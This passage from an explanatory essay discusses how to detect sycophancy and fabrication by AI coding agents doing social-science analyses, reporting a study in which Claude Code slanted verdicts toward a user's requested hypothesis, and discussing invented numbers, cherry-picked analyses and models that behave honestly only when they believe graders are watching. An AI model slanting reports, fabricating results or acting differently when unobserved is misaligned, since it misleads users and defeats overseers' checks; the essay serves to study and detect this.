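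In a third version, every number is sound and only the conclusion is biased towards what the user wants. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, 20 times each. When the prompt told them to select the defensible results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, though its estimates barely changed. Codex rose only from 3 to 5. Checking the numbers would have found nothing wrong with either agent's work.

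Changing only the user's opinion between paired prompts would also have revealed little. When the prompt said only that the researcher believed the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 5 of 20 runs and Codex in 4 of 20, which is within chance variation. Claude Code's verdicts depended much more on what the researcher asked for than on what the researcher believed. Developers should therefore vary users' requests as well as their opinions, although a changed verdict may then reflect obedience rather than sycophancy. Either way, the report misleads the user if it doesn't mention the selection.

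A practical remedy for biased verdicts is to set the decision rule before the analysis starts. Under the neutral prompt, 10 of Claude Code's 20 conclusions cited a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the prompt to favour the hypothesis, only 2 did. If the developer requires such a rule and stores it, a program can check the verdict against it.

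Finally, the agent might have worked honestly and still be wrong, for instance because the people who joined the scheme were already more likely to get a raise. The table compares the checks. The last column is a prediction based on OpenAI's results, since nobody appears to have tested confessions on this case.

| What the agent did | Log and rerun | Paired prompts | Confession |
|---|---|---|---|
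| Invented the numbers | catch it | catch it if the user's view or request made the difference | likely to admit it |
| Reported the best of many analyses | rerun misses it; log may show it | catch it if the choice follows the user | admits it only if it sees the selection as a fault |
| Ran sound analyses but slanted the verdict | miss it without a rule set in advance | catch it if the verdict follows the user | admits it only if it sees the slant as a fault |
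| Made an honest mistake in the design | miss it | miss it | misses it |

Only a person or system that understands wages and training schemes is likely to find the honest mistake. Such a reviewer would be useful in the other cases too, but expensive, and so can be reserved for reports that have passed the cheaper checks.

### If one habit lies behind both

These checks assume that a model behaves much the same whether or not anyone is testing it. That assumption is unsafe if sycophancy and fabrication both come from a habit of doing what the grader seems to reward. The reward-seeking study of o3's checkpoints suggests that training can strengthen such a habit. A model with this habit could give steady answers to paired prompts and accurate reports in an honesty test because it believed graders rewarded them there, and behave differently where it believed they didn't. Passing both kinds of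 test would then be weaker evidence than it seems, because the same habit would explain both results.

A developer in this position would want to know how honest a model is on average and whether its honesty changes with its beliefs about grading. It would also want evidence from ordinary use. This is fairly easy to get for fabrication, because the developer can check a random sample of the model's reports against the logs of its work. If the log has no test run in it, a claim that the tests passed is false, whatever the model believed about its grader. Sycophancy can't be checked this way, because a real conversation shows only what the model told one user. To find out what it would have told someone with the opposite opinion, the developer has to run another test.
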